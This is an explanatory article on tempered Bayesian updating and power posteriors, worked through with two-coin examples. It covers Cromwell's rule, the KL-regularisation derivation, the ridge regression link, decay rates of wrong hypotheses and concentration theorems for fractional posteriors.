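# Tempered and regularised Bayesian updating: learning more slowly so that no hypothesis is ruled out

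## What does Bayes' rule do to a hypothesis that is losing?

Bayesian updating is a method for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. An agent, which may be a person or a program, starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each a weight, so that the weights sum to one. To apply Bayes' rule after an observation, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under the corresponding hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one again. Statisticians use the rule to fit models, and many philosophers treat it as the standard for how a rational agent should learn.

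Tempered and regularised updating modify Bayes' rule so that the weights on hypotheses move less. Some versions count each observation as less than a full one, or gradually discount old ones. Others return a little weight to every hypothesis after each step. All are meant to address the same problem, which is that the plain rule can push a losing hypothesis down to a weight so small that the agent takes a very long time to favour it if the evidence later turns. An example with two coins shows how small the weight can get and how long the recovery can take.

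### Two coins

Suppose a coin is either type A, which lands heads 70% of the time, or type B, which lands heads 30% of the time. The prior is the weights on the two hypotheses before any flips, here one half each. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true, so after one head the likelihood is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The posterior is the weights after the data are seen, and one head raises A's weight from 0.5 to 0.7.

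A long run of flips is easier to follow using the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's weight to B's. Each head adds 0.847 (the logarithm of 0.7/0.3) and each tail subtracts the same amount. Good (1979) recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that Alan Turing counted evidence this way as a wartime codebreaker. Turing's unit was the deciban. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and one head adds 3.7 decibans. Good thought that a deciban or half of one was about the smallest change people can perceive intuitively.

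If 100 flips give 70 heads and 30 tails, the 40 surplus heads put the log-odds at 33.9, or 147 decibans. B's weight is then about 2 in 10^15.

The average gain per flip is 0.339. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a hypothesis from the truth is the average log-likelihood advantage per observation that the true distribution has over it. If the coin is of type A, B's divergence is therefore 0.339, and the logarithm of B's weight falls by an average of that much per flip for as long as the flipping continues.

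The agent is right to give type B such a tiny weight if the coin is one of the two types and stays that way. Good credits Turing with noticing that the Bayes factor against a true hypothesis (the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds against it) averages exactly one. A quantity that is never negative and averages one can reach a value K with probability at most 1/K. So if the coin had been of type B all along, the chance of flips this favourable to A would have been at most 2 in 10^15.

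### When the coin changes

Suppose the agent assumes that the coin stays the same, but somebody swaps it for one of type B after the hundredth flip. The log-odds now fall by 0.339 per flip on average, and they must fall by 33.9 to reach even odds. The agent needs about 100 more flips, give or take 23 or so, just to get back to that point.

Most of that delay comes from evidence the agent hardly needed. Its confidence in A passes 99% after about 15 flips. The other 85 flips barely change its forecasts, but they still add to A's lead, and evidence for B has to cancel that whole lead before the odds are even. If the coin had behaved like A for 1,000 flips, returning to even odds would take about 1,000 more.

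Log-loss measures how much the delay worsens the agent's forecasts. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 70% heads has a loss of 0.36 if heads comes up and 1.20 if tails does. Over the first 100 flips, a forecaster who always trusts A has a total loss of 61.1, and one who always trusts B has a total loss of 95.0. The difference, 33.9, is again the log-odds. The Bayesian agent, who has to find out which coin it is, has a total loss of 61.8.

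Regret is a forecaster's total loss minus that of a chosen comparison forecaster, so the agent's regret against A is about 0.7. Koolen's *Machine Learning Theory. Lecture 9* shows that regret against any single hypothesis is at most minus the logarithm of its prior weight, which is 0.69 for two equally weighted hypotheses. The bound holds wherever the data come from.

It therefore still holds after the swap, but it is little help there. If the second hundred flips give 30 heads, A and B tie over the full 200, and the agent's total loss of 156.1 equals theirs, so its regret against the better of them is zero. But a forecaster who used A for the first hundred flips and B for the second would have lost only 122.2. Although the agent followed Bayes' rule exactly, it also did worse than a forecaster who learned nothing and said 50% every time, who would have lost 138.6.

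Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, found the same problem in a larger simulation, with 20,000 forecasters over 1,400 rounds. The best forecaster changed every 200 rounds among a pool of three. Their standard update is Bayes' rule when the score is log-loss, but this experiment used squared error, so it tested a close relative of Bayes' rule. The standard update shifted its weight to the first good forecaster and then got "stuck" with it. The coin example suggests that this happened because the second forecaster needs 200 good rounds to cancel a lead built up over 200 rounds, and by then its turn is over. Versions of the update that redistributed a little weight each round recovered after the shifts.

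### When neither coin is right

The list of hypotheses may also leave out the process that produced the data, in which case the model is misspecified. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) states that the prior and likelihood are almost never both exactly right in practice, and that collecting more data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally does not fix a wrong model.

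If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the agent still considers only A and B, A's divergence from the truth is 0.023 per flip and B's is 0.192. The log-odds of A over B therefore rise by the difference, 0.169, per flip on average. After 100 flips with 60 heads, they reach 16.9. The agent is then almost certain of A and forecasts heads with 70% probability, although the true rate is 60%.

More flips only strengthen this effect. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) proves that, under suitable conditions, the weight of any set of hypotheses tends to zero unless the set contains the best-fitting ones or others arbitrarily close to them. The result grew out of an analogy with natural selection, in which hypotheses are competing strains and likelihood is fitness. The analogy can be extended to the swapped coin. Bayes' rule has selection but no mutation,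 so a strain that has dwindled can begin to recover only when the environment favours it again.

### Three meanings of "keeping a hypothesis alive"

Protecting a losing hypothesis can mean keeping its weight above zero, making it fall more slowly, or stopping it from falling below a fixed minimum. The table compares plain Bayes' rule with two other updates. One counts each flip as a tenth of a flip (a simple case of a power posterior), and the other raises B's weight to 1% whenever Bayes' rule would take it lower.

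| Update | B's weight after 70 heads in 100 flips | Flips to reach 99% for A | Flips back to even odds after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayes' rule | 2 in 10^15 | about 15 | about 100 |
| Each flip counts a tenth | 3% | about 140 | about 100 |
| Bayes' rule with a 1% floor | 1% | about 15 | about 15 |

Discounting every flip leaves B with much more weight, but it does not reduce the number of flips B needs to return to even odds (last column), because the discount also applies to the evidence for B. The floor does reduce that number, but the agent with the floor never becomes fully convinced of A. Its forecast stays at 69.6% heads, whereas A alone would give 70%.

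Plain Bayes' rule already keeps positive weights above zero, unless the agent observes something that has probability zero under a hypothesis. This is because multiplying a positive weight by a positive likelihood always gives a positive number. Suppose we add a two-headed coin, C, to the list, with equal priors. Ten heads in a row raise C's weight to 97%. A single tail then reduces it to zero, and no later evidence can raise it again, since zero times anything is zero. On a computer, rounding can also reduce a weight to zero. After about 2,200 flips of the type-A coin, B's weight is too small for the standard double-precision format, so a program that stores the weight itself, instead of its logarithm, will round it to zero.

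### Cromwell's rule

The best-known advice on this subject concerns the prior. The statistician Dennis Lindley called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* states that nobody should give an event probability 1 unless logic shows it to be true, or probability 0 unless logic shows it to be false. Lindley advised giving the claim that the moon is made of green cheese one chance in a million, because otherwise an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would leave you unmoved. Lindley (1980) even suggested, in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, that zero probabilities are in a sense unreasonable.

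Philosophers discuss a closely related principle called Regularity, which says that an agent should give a probability above zero to any logically consistent proposition they have an opinion about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes arguments for and against it. In its favour, John Kemeny and Abner Shimony showed in 1955 that an agent who violates Regularity can end up accepting a set of bets that cannot win and might lose. One objection is that learning from evidence violates Regularity anyway, because an agent who becomes certain that a coin landed tails must give heads a probability of zero. Defenders can answer with a generalised update rule that allows for uncertain evidence and need not reduce any probability to zero.

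A harder objection involves an agent who spreads belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin between 0 and 1. This agent gives every exact value, including perfect fairness, probability zero, yet does not seem incoherent. The objection is serious for continuous ranges but does not apply to a short list like A and B, where the advice is sensible and has no drawbacks.

Cromwell's rule cannot keep a weight high. B's weight of 2 in 10^15 complies with the rule, and so does Lindley's one in a million, from which B would need about 40 flips of a coin that behaves as B predicts to reach even odds. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, make the general point that a hypothesis with a very low prior needs a "tremendous amount of new evidence" before its probability can become very high. A positive prior guarantees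 that a hypothesis can recover, provided no observation rules it out, but how long recovery takes depends on how the agent updates, which Cromwell's rule does not address.

### The trade-off

A slower update takes longer to find the truth, and loses less when the hypotheses or the world are not as the agent assumed.

Learning more slowly has a clear disadvantage when the assumptions hold. In *Soft-Bayes*, Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019) analyse an update designed to slow Bayes down. Their bound on regret against a single hypothesis is inversely proportional to the speed, so at a tenth of full speed the bound for the two coins rises from 0.69 to 6.9. They conclude that full speed is optimal if the only aim is to match the best single hypothesis. The discounted update in the table is a different rule, but it also does worse than plain Bayes. Over the first hundred flips, it loses about 2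 more than a forecaster who knew the coin was A, compared with 0.7 more for plain Bayes.

After the swap, the ranking reverses. Over the second hundred flips, plain Bayes loses about 33 more than a forecaster who knew about the swap. The discounted update loses about 22 more than that forecaster, because its forecasts start to shift sooner than those of plain Bayes, although it reaches even odds no earlier. The update with the 1% floor loses only about 5 more.

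The 60% coin gives a similar result at first. After 100 flips the discounted update forecasts 64% heads, much closer to the truth than the plain rule's 70%. But its log-odds are still climbing, at a tenth of the plain rule's speed, and with enough flips its forecast will also end up at 70%.

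## What is a power posterior, and what justifies it?

The update that counted each flip as a tenth of a flip is a simple power posterior. To compute one, the agent raises the likelihood of each hypothesis to a power α, multiplies the result by the prior weight, and rescales so that the weights sum to one:

new weight of h = prior weight of h × (likelihood of h)^α ÷ (sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

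A power of 1 gives Bayes' rule. Powers between 0 and 1 make the data count for less, and powers above 1 make them count for more. With two hypotheses, the log-odds are easier to work with:

new log-odds = prior log-odds + α × (log-likelihood of A − log-likelihood of B)

In the example of coins A and B, each head adds 0.424 to the log-odds of A at power 0.5, instead of 0.847 under Bayes' rule, so one head raises A's weight from 50% to 60% instead of 70%. After 70 heads in 100 flips, B's weight is about 4 in 10^8, compared with 2 in 10^15 under Bayes' rule and 3% at power 0.1.

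At power 0 every likelihood becomes one, so the agent keeps the prior. As the power grows without limit, all the weight goes to the best-fitting hypothesis, however small its prior weight. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, warn against treating that upper limit as a safe default. Suppose the list contains every possible bias of a coin, and a type-A coin lands tails three times running, which happens 2.7% of the time. The best-fitting bias is then zero, and an agent who trusts it completely will forecast that heads can never happen, which is a worse forecast than any finite power would give.

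### A compromise between the data and the prior

The main argument for this formula treats updating as a compromise. The agent wants weights that favour hypotheses with a low log-loss on the data, but does not want to move far from the prior. So it chooses the weights that minimise

expected log-loss + (1/α) × KL divergence of the new weights from the prior

The expected log-loss is the average of the hypotheses' losses under the new weights. The KL divergence has the same formula as before, but here it compares the new weights with the prior weights rather than the true process with a hypothesis. It is the average, under the new weights, of the logarithm of the ratio of new weight to old. It is zero if the weights don't change and grows as they move away from the prior.

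The table shows the trade-off after a single head, starting from equal weights.

| A's new weight | Expected log-loss | KL from the prior | Total at power 1 | Total at power 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.780 | 0 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 60.4% | 0.692 | 0.022 | 0.714 | **0.736** |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.082 | **0.693** | 0.775 |
| 100% | 0.357 | 0.693 | 1.050 | 1.743 |

At power 1, the total is lowest at 70%, which is the Bayesian answer. At power 0.5, the penalty counts double and the total is lowest at 60.4%, which is the power posterior.

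The general proof is short. Multiply the objective by α, which does not change where its minimum lies. The two terms then combine into a single average, under the new weights, of

log [ new weight ÷ (prior weight × likelihood^α) ]

Apart from a constant, that average is the KL divergence of the new weights from the power posterior. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the power posterior is the unique minimiser. Zhang (2006) proves this in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* with a factor λ in front of the KL term, which makes the minimiser the posterior at power 1/λ.

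### The match with ridge regression

Regularisation adds a penalty that keeps a fitted model close to some default, so that it does not overfit the data. The derivation shows that tempering is a form of regularisation in which the prior is the default and 1/α is the strength of the penalty.

In linear regression the correspondence is exact. Ridge regression fits coefficients by minimising the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls them towards zero. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, consider n observations with normal noise of variance 1 and an independent standard normal prior on each coefficient. The mean of the power posterior is then the ridge estimate with λ = 1/(nα), so halving the power α doubles the penalty λ.

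The simplest regression has no predictors and estimates only an average. If ten measurements average 2.0, the ridge estimate is 2.0/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty. At power 1 the penalty is 0.1 and the estimate is 1.82. At power 0.1 the penalty is 1 and the estimate is 1.00, halfway to the prior mean of zero. Unlike the ridge estimate alone, the power posterior also has a spread. Its standard deviation rises from 0.30 at power 1 to 0.71 at power 0.1. With 1,000 measurements at power 0.1, the penalty is only 0.01 and the estimate is 1.98. A fixed power therefore reduces the data's influence, but enough data can still outweigh the prior.

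### How much the derivation justifies

Minimising this objective gives the power posterior. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, offer a reason to minimise it that does not require any hypothesis to be true. They treat the choice of a posterior as a decision under uncertainty. Because the data and the prior are separate sources of information, they sum two losses, one for departing from each. Following decision theory, they measure the loss on the data by its expected value. They then require that updating on one observation and then another give the same weights as updating on both together. They prove that the penalty for leaving the prior must then be the KL divergence.

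Jewson gives the usual reason for using log-loss on the data. Log-loss is the only scoring rule that both rewards a forecaster for stating the true probabilities and depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

Bissiri and colleagues reinterpret a hypothesis's weight as the degree of belief that it has the lowest expected loss of any on the list. When the list omits the true process, the weight cannot sensibly be the probability that the hypothesis is true, since the agent may know that all of the hypotheses are false. For log-loss, the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the agent's near-certainty in A can then be a correct belief that A is closer to the truth than B. According to Jewson, the update is valid for someone who agrees that the objective measures what they want from a posterior.

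The argument does not supply a value for α. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026), which uses the same framework, notes that the argument fixes the KL penalty only up to a positive scale, and the power is one divided by that scale. Some losses, such as squared error, have no natural units, so the analyst has to choose the scale. Log-loss has a natural scale because probabilities must sum to one, and Bissiri and colleagues regard the update with log-loss as fully specified, with a power of 1.

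Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, go further and argue that tempering at any positive power stays within Bayesian principles, because it is a special case of this generalised update. That shows the framework permits tempering, but it gives no reason to prefer a power of 0.5 to a power of 1. Any such reason has to come from something about the data or the hypotheses.

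### Counting the data as a smaller sample

The most direct interpretation of the power is that n observations count as αn. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, describe it as adjusting the sample size. (Their own reason for tempering is that the data may be slightly corrupted.)

If an agent initially considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely and then sees 70 heads and 30 tails, Bayes' rule gives a mean bias of 69.6% with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. Raising the likelihood to the power 0.1 gives a mean of 66.7% and a standard deviation of 13 points, exactly what Bayes' rule would give after 7 heads and 3 tails. Miller and Dunson show that raising the likelihood to a power is likewise equivalent to using a smaller sample in a wide class of standard models with matching priors.

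The power posterior keeps the proportions of the full record and reduces only the confidence the agent draws from them. Throwing away 90 flips at random could change those proportions. The remaining ten would contain five heads or fewer about 14% of the time, and would then fail to favour A.

### Correcting for duplicated records

Sometimes the real sample is smaller than the recorded one. Suppose somebody flips a coin ten times and gets 7 heads and 3 tails, but a faulty program saves each result ten times, so the file shows 70 heads and 30 tails. An agent who treats these as 100 separate flips will give B a weight of 2 in 10^15, when the real evidence supports 3%.

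Recording every observation k times raises the likelihood to the power k, and tempering with a power of 1/k cancels this. If ten coin flips are each recorded ten times, an agent who updates at power 0.1 reaches the same weights as a Bayesian who saw each flip once.

The correction is exact only if every observation has the same number of copies. If the program saved the heads ten times and the tails once, no single power would correct for the copies. Near-copies are also harder to correct for than exact copies. People who train image classifiers often add altered versions of each picture, such as mirror images. Ng and colleagues describe an analysis by Kapoor and others, who concluded that this implicitly raises the likelihood to a power equal to the number of versions, so applying the reciprocal power should approximately restore the standard posterior. Kapoor and others were trying to explain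 why sharpened posteriors often predict better in these classifiers, but the correction did not fully resolve that puzzle.

### Replacing the hypotheses with less extreme ones

Tempering can also amount to exact Bayesian updating on a different list of hypotheses. Raising A's probabilities for heads and tails, 0.7 and 0.3, to the power 0.5 gives 0.837 and 0.548. Dividing each by their sum, 1.384, gives a coin with 60.4% heads. The same steps turn B into a coin with 39.6% heads.

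An agent who applies plain Bayes' rule to these two milder coins will have the same weights after every flip as one who applies power 0.5 to A and B, because the sum, 1.384, is the same for both coins and so cancels. Ng and colleagues give the equivalent result for measurements with normal noise of known size, where tempering divides the noise variance by the power. A power of 0.5 is therefore the same as assuming twice the noise variance.

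The two agents can make different forecasts even when their weights agree. After 100 flips with 70 heads, both are almost certain of their leading coin, yet one forecasts heads with 70% probability and the other with 60%. Ng and colleagues compared the two ways of forecasting in neural networks. The softened forecasts generally had a lower log-loss on three regression datasets and on a set of handwritten digits, but not on a harder set of photographs.

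The interpretation fails when the sums differ between hypotheses. For a fair coin the two square roots add up to 1.414, about 2% more than for A. If the list contains A and a fair coin with equal priors, each flip under tempering leaves the fair coin's odds about 2% higher than Bayes' rule on the softened coins would. Over 100 flips this multiplies its odds by 8.4. If 70 of those flips are heads, the power posterior gives the fair coin a probability of 1.6%, while exact Bayes on the softened coins gives it 0.2%. The prior could be adjusted to absorb the difference, but it would then depend on how many flips the agent was going to see.

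The same problem arises when the noise level is unknown. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that lowering the power has the same effect as raising the noise variance in the exponent of the normal likelihood, but not in the factor that multiplies the exponential. An agent learning the noise level therefore cannot treat tempering as just an increase in noise.

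*Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), a review, describes a reinterpretation that does not require equal sums. For each outcome, it divides the hypothesis's probability by the best hypothesis's probability, raises this ratio to the power α, and multiplies the result by the true probability. If A is the truth, the fair coin at power 0.5 becomes a hypothesis that gives heads 59.2% and tails 38.7%. We can assign the missing 2.1% to an outcome that never occurs. Applying Bayes' rule to A and this altered coin gives exactly the power posterior, including the 1.6% figure. The method works whenever the altered probabilities add up to no more than one. It helps to explain and analyse tempering, but an agent could not use it to update, because building the altered coin requires knowing the truth.

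### The order of the data

With a fixed power α, each observation adds α times its log-likelihood ratio to the log-odds, so the total does not depend on the order of the observations or how the agent groups them. At power 0.5, a head adds 0.424 and a tail subtracts 0.424, so one of each leaves the log-odds unchanged in either order. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, connect this additive property to the KL penalty. The agent can also easily remove an observation by subtracting the amount it added, provided that no weight has reached zero.

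Changing the power between observations can break this. If the agent gives the first flip full power and the second half power, a head then a tail leaves A at 60%, while a tail then a head leaves it at 40%. A power that depends on the total number of observations avoids this problem if the agent always recomputes from the original prior and the full record, rather than updating its previous weights with the new data.

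### Tempering the likelihood or the whole posterior

The power posterior tempers only the likelihood. Research on neural networks often tempers the prior too, and "cold posteriors" in that field are usually defined this way. The two versions give the same result when all hypotheses have equal priors, but can differ a great deal otherwise.

Suppose A starts at 1% and B at 99%. Under Bayes' rule, A becomes more probable than B after six more heads than tails. With a power of 0.5 on the likelihood alone, it takes eleven, because the evidence counts half as much while the prior still counts in full. With a power of 0.5 on the whole posterior, it takes six again, because the prior and the evidence both count half as much. The more probable hypothesis is then always the same as under Bayes' rule, but the gap between the two is smaller. At power 0, tempering only the likelihood leaves A at 1%, whereas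 tempering the whole posterior moves it to 50%.

For a normal prior centred on zero, raising the prior to a power only changes its variance. Ng and colleagues therefore suggest that many arguments about tempered likelihoods also apply to tempered posteriors with a rescaled prior.

Another method tempers the whole posterior after every observation. At power 0.5, starting from even odds, a head takes the log-odds to 0.424. A tail then takes them to half of (0.424 − 0.847), or −0.212, so the agent slightly favours B. If the tail comes first, the agent ends up slightly favouring A. The latest flip counts most because each update shrinks the weight of earlier evidence again. The agent therefore gradually forgets old evidence, which suits a changing world better than a fixed one.

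When hypotheses come in groups, tempering also has to be applied to each hypothesis, not to the group's average likelihood. Suppose an agent gives half its weight to a fair coin and a quarter each to A and B, and then sees two heads. Bayes' rule gives the biased coins a combined weight of 53.7%. Tempering each coin's likelihood at power 0.5 gives them exactly 50%, but averaging the likelihoods of A and B and then tempering the average gives them 51.9%. Grünwald and van Ommen define the update on individual hypotheses, as this section does.

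They also note that a tempered agent gives the same pair of flips different probabilities depending on whether it forecasts them together or separately. With A and B equally weighted, the joint forecast for two heads is 29%. A Bayesian who forecasts one flip at a time, and updates in between, gets 50% × 58%, which is also 29%. At power 0.5, the forecast for the second flip is only 54.2%, and the product is 27.1%.

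### The names

"Power posterior", "tempered posterior", "fractional posterior" and "α-posterior" usually mean the distribution defined at the start of this section. "Fractional" normally implies a power below 1, as in *Bayesian fractional posteriors* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang, 2016). "Gibbs posterior" is a broader term, since it allows any loss in place of log-loss. "Generalised posterior" can mean either a power posterior or a Gibbs posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen trace the general idea back at least to Vladimir Vovk's work in 1990.

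The names for the power itself are more confusing, because "temperature" can mean the power or its reciprocal.

| Work | Symbol | Name in that work | Value in terms of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Dunson | ζ | power | α |
| Grünwald and van Ommen | η | learning rate | α |
| McLatchie and colleagues | τ | temperature or learning rate | α |
| Ng and colleagues | β | inverse temperature | α, applied to the prior too |
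| Ng and colleagues | T | temperature | 1/α |
| Zhang | λ | regularisation parameter | 1/α |

Here temperature always means 1/α, as in physics, so a warm posterior is flatter than the Bayesian one and a cold posterior is sharper.

### Zero stays zero

Tempering greatly reduces the effect of an unlikely observation. If an observation has a one-in-a-million probability under a hypothesis, Bayes' rule multiplies the hypothesis's weight by a millionth before rescaling, while tempering with a power of 0.5 multiplies it by a thousandth.

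Tempering can't save a hypothesis that gives the observed data zero probability, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The hypothesis that a coin is two-headed therefore loses all its weight at the first tail, however small the power. Minimising the objective has the same result, because the log-loss of an impossible observation is infinite, so leaving any weight on that hypothesis makes the expected loss infinite. Only a power of 0 would let the hypothesis keep its weight, and an agent who uses that power learns nothing.

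## How much more slowly do wrong hypotheses lose weight?

With a finite list and a fixed power α, a wrong hypothesis still loses weight exponentially, but at α times the speed of Bayes' rule. Each observation adds, on average, α times the rival's KL disadvantage to the log-odds of the best hypothesis over the rival. The disadvantage is the rival's KL divergence from the truth minus the best hypothesis's. By the law of large numbers, the total after n observations is close to n times the average, so

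weight of the rival ≈ constant × exp(−α × n × KL disadvantage)

When coin A is the truth, B's disadvantage is 0.339 per flip. From equal priors, B's weight reaches 1% when the log-odds reach 4.6, the logarithm of 99. That typically takes 14 flips at power 1, 27 at power 0.5 and 136 at power 0.1. (The lead grows in whole heads, so the average waiting times are slightly longer, at 15, 27.5 and 137.5 flips.)

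A rival's similarity to A can affect how slowly it loses weight much more than the power does. The table gives the typical number of flips before a single rival with the same prior as A falls to 1%.

| Rival | KL divergence per flip | Power 1 | Power 0.5 | Power 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (30% heads) | 0.339 | 14 | 27 | 136 |
| Fair coin | 0.082 | 56 | 112 | 558 |
| 65% coin | 0.0056 | 820 | 1,600 | 8,200 |

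If all three rivals are on the list, the 65% coin soon holds nearly all the weight that A does not.

The formula also applies when none of the listed hypotheses is true. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, B's disadvantage relative to A is 0.169 per flip. B's weight then falls to 1% after about 27 flips at power 1 and 54 at power 0.5.

A fixed power does not make the agent less likely to favour the wrong coin. If A is the truth, the log-odds for A after 100 flips average 33.9 with a standard deviation of 7.8 at power 1, and 16.9 with a standard deviation of 3.9 at power 0.5. Tempering shrinks the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. With equal priors, the tempered agent favours B on the same sequences of flips as the Bayesian, but with less confidence.

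### A power that shrinks as the data grow

In simulations, Ray and colleagues (2026) found that some methods for tuning the power give smaller values in larger samples. If the agent applies a power αₙ to the whole record of n observations, the exponent becomes αₙ × n × KL disadvantage. How quickly B loses weight then depends on how fast αₙ × n grows. The table shows B's typical weight when A is true.

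| Power | After 100 flips | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 | Flips to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in 10^15 | 10^−1,472 | 10^−147,191 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 10^−147 | 10^−14,719 | 136 |
| 1/√n | 3% | 2 in 10^15 | 10^−147 | 184 |
| (log n)/n | 17% | 4% | 0.9% | 770,000 |
| 1/n | 42% | 42% | 42% | never |

At power 1/√n, B's weight falls as exp(−0.339√n), which is slower than exponential but still fast. At (log n)/n, it falls as exp(−0.339 log n), or n^(−0.339). Some updates that replace the KL divergence with a different penalty also produce this polynomial decay. At 1/n, the exponent stops growing because even a million flips count as one. At 10/n, the record always counts as ten flips, so B's weight stops falling at 3%.

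An agent that updates one flip at a time, and cannot go back to the full record, might instead give the i-th flip a power of 1/i. The powers add up to roughly log n after n flips, so B's weight decays polynomially and is still about 15% after 100 flips. But later flips count for less, so if somebody swaps the coin for one of type B after the hundredth flip, the agent needs about 18,000 more flips to return to even odds, while the Bayesian needs about 100.

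### Lucky hypotheses in an infinite list

The law of large numbers guarantees that each wrong hypothesis eventually loses its weight. If there are infinitely many hypotheses, this may not be enough, because at any given time some wrong ones may happen to fit the data so far extremely well.

Suppose a machine produces random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we divide this range into many narrow cells. Each rival hypothesis gives half of the cells probability zero and doubles the probability of the rest. There is one rival for every way of choosing which half gets zero. All of them are badly wrong, since half of the machine's numbers will land in cells that have probability zero under any given rival.

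After n numbers, about one rival in 2^n survives, meaning that no number has landed in its empty cells. Each number was twice as likely under a surviving rival as under the truth, so the survivor's likelihood is 2^n times higher. Under Bayes' rule these two factors cancel, and the rivals as a group keep the weight they started with. At power α, each survivor's advantage is only 2^(αn), so the group's weight relative to the truth shrinks by a factor of 2^((1−α)n). At power 0.5, twenty numbers reduce it about a thousandfold.

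With a fixed number of cells, Bayes' rule also settles on the true hypothesis eventually, because numbers in more than half of the cells rule out every rival. It can fail permanently only if the list includes ever finer divisions without limit.

### The average of a tempered likelihood ratio

The two coins show the same effect on a small scale. If A is the truth, a head multiplies the ratio of B's likelihood to A's by 3/7, and a tail multiplies it by 7/3. This factor averages exactly one, a result Good credits to Turing. The ratio therefore still averages one after 100 flips, even though it is typically about 2 in 10^15. The average comes almost entirely from very rare sequences that favour B. The data will hardly ever favour a single given rival this strongly, but in an infinite list there may always be some rival that they do.

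At power 0.5, the two factors are 0.655 and 1.528, with an average of 0.917. Over 100 flips, the average ratio falls to 0.917^100, or about 0.00016. Tempering makes even the average shrink because it reduces the contribution of the lucky sequences.

For any hypothesis h and independent observations, the general formula is

average of (likelihood of h ÷ likelihood of the truth)^α = exp(−(1−α) × n × D_α)

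where D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α between the hypothesis and the truth:

D_α = −1/(1−α) × log of the sum, over all outcomes x, of h(x)^α × p(x)^(1−α)

Here h(x) is the probability of x under the hypothesis and p(x) is its true probability. For powers between 0 and 1, the Rényi divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It grows with α and approaches a KL divergence as α approaches 1, but with the roles of hypothesis and truth swapped.

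The table shows how fast the typical value and the average of B's tempered likelihood ratio fall. Both columns give the drop in the logarithm per flip.

| Power | Typical fall (α × KL) | Fall of the average ((1−α) × D_α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.169 | 0.087 |
| 0.9 | 0.305 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.339 | 0 |

Raising the power always speeds up the typical fall. For these two coins, though, the average falls fastest at power 0.5 and does not fall at power 1.

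### Why prior mass near the truth is enough

The shrinking average leads to a short proof that a tempered posterior concentrates.

The first step is to bound a sum over all hypotheses whose Rényi divergence from the truth exceeds some threshold r. Each term is a hypothesis's prior weight times its tempered likelihood ratio. Averaged over data sets, the sum is at most exp(−(1−α)nr), however many hypotheses there are, because averages add and the prior weights sum to at most one. A quantity that is never negative rarely exceeds its average by a large factor, so the sum is also tiny for nearly all data sets.

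The next step is to show that the contribution of hypotheses near the truth shrinks more slowly. Suppose the prior gives probability at least exp(−nε²) to hypotheses whose KL divergence is at most ε² and whose log-likelihood ratios vary little. With high probability, their combined contribution then falls no faster than exp(−nε²) raised to a small constant power. If (1−α)r is a large enough multiple of ε², the distant hypotheses have a negligible share.

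Bhattacharya and colleagues give explicit constants. If the prior condition holds and nε² is at least 2, hypotheses with a Rényi divergence above 5ε²/(1−α) have a combined weight of at most exp(−nε²). This holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(2nε²).

If an agent gives every bias of a coin equal prior weight and sees 1,000 flips of coin A, the condition holds with ε² = 0.004. At power 0.5, the theorem then guarantees with at least 87% probability that 98% of the weight lies on biases between 51% and 86%. This guarantee is very loose, because the posterior's actual standard deviation is about 2 percentage points, but the theorem is useful because it applies to so many lists and priors.

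In *Semiparametric Inference Using Fractional Posteriors*, L'Huillier, Travis and colleagues (2023) credit Walker and Hjort (2001) with showing that tempered posteriors converge to the truth without a condition on the complexity of the list of hypotheses, and Zhang (2006) with establishing the rates of convergence. Bhattacharya and colleagues extended the theory to misspecified models and to observations that are not independent.

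### What the ordinary posterior needs in addition

At power 1, the standard proofs need a way to rule out wrong hypotheses that fit the data well by chance. *Bayesian model selection consistency and oracle inequality with intractable marginal likelihood* (Yang and Pati, 2017) describes the usual requirement. For every hypothesis at a distance greater than ε from the truth, there must be a statistical test that separates the truth from that hypothesis and its close neighbours, with error probabilities that fall exponentially in nε².

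To combine these tests, the proofs also limit the list's complexity. The number of small regions needed to cover most of the list can grow at most exponentially in nε², and the prior must give exponentially little weight to everything outside those regions. The second requirement excludes many heavy-tailed priors, which give substantial weight to extreme values. Bhattacharya and colleagues show that tempering allows such priors for unknown means in mixtures of several normal distributions. They also obtain near-optimal rates for estimating a convex function without calculating how complex the set of convex functions is.

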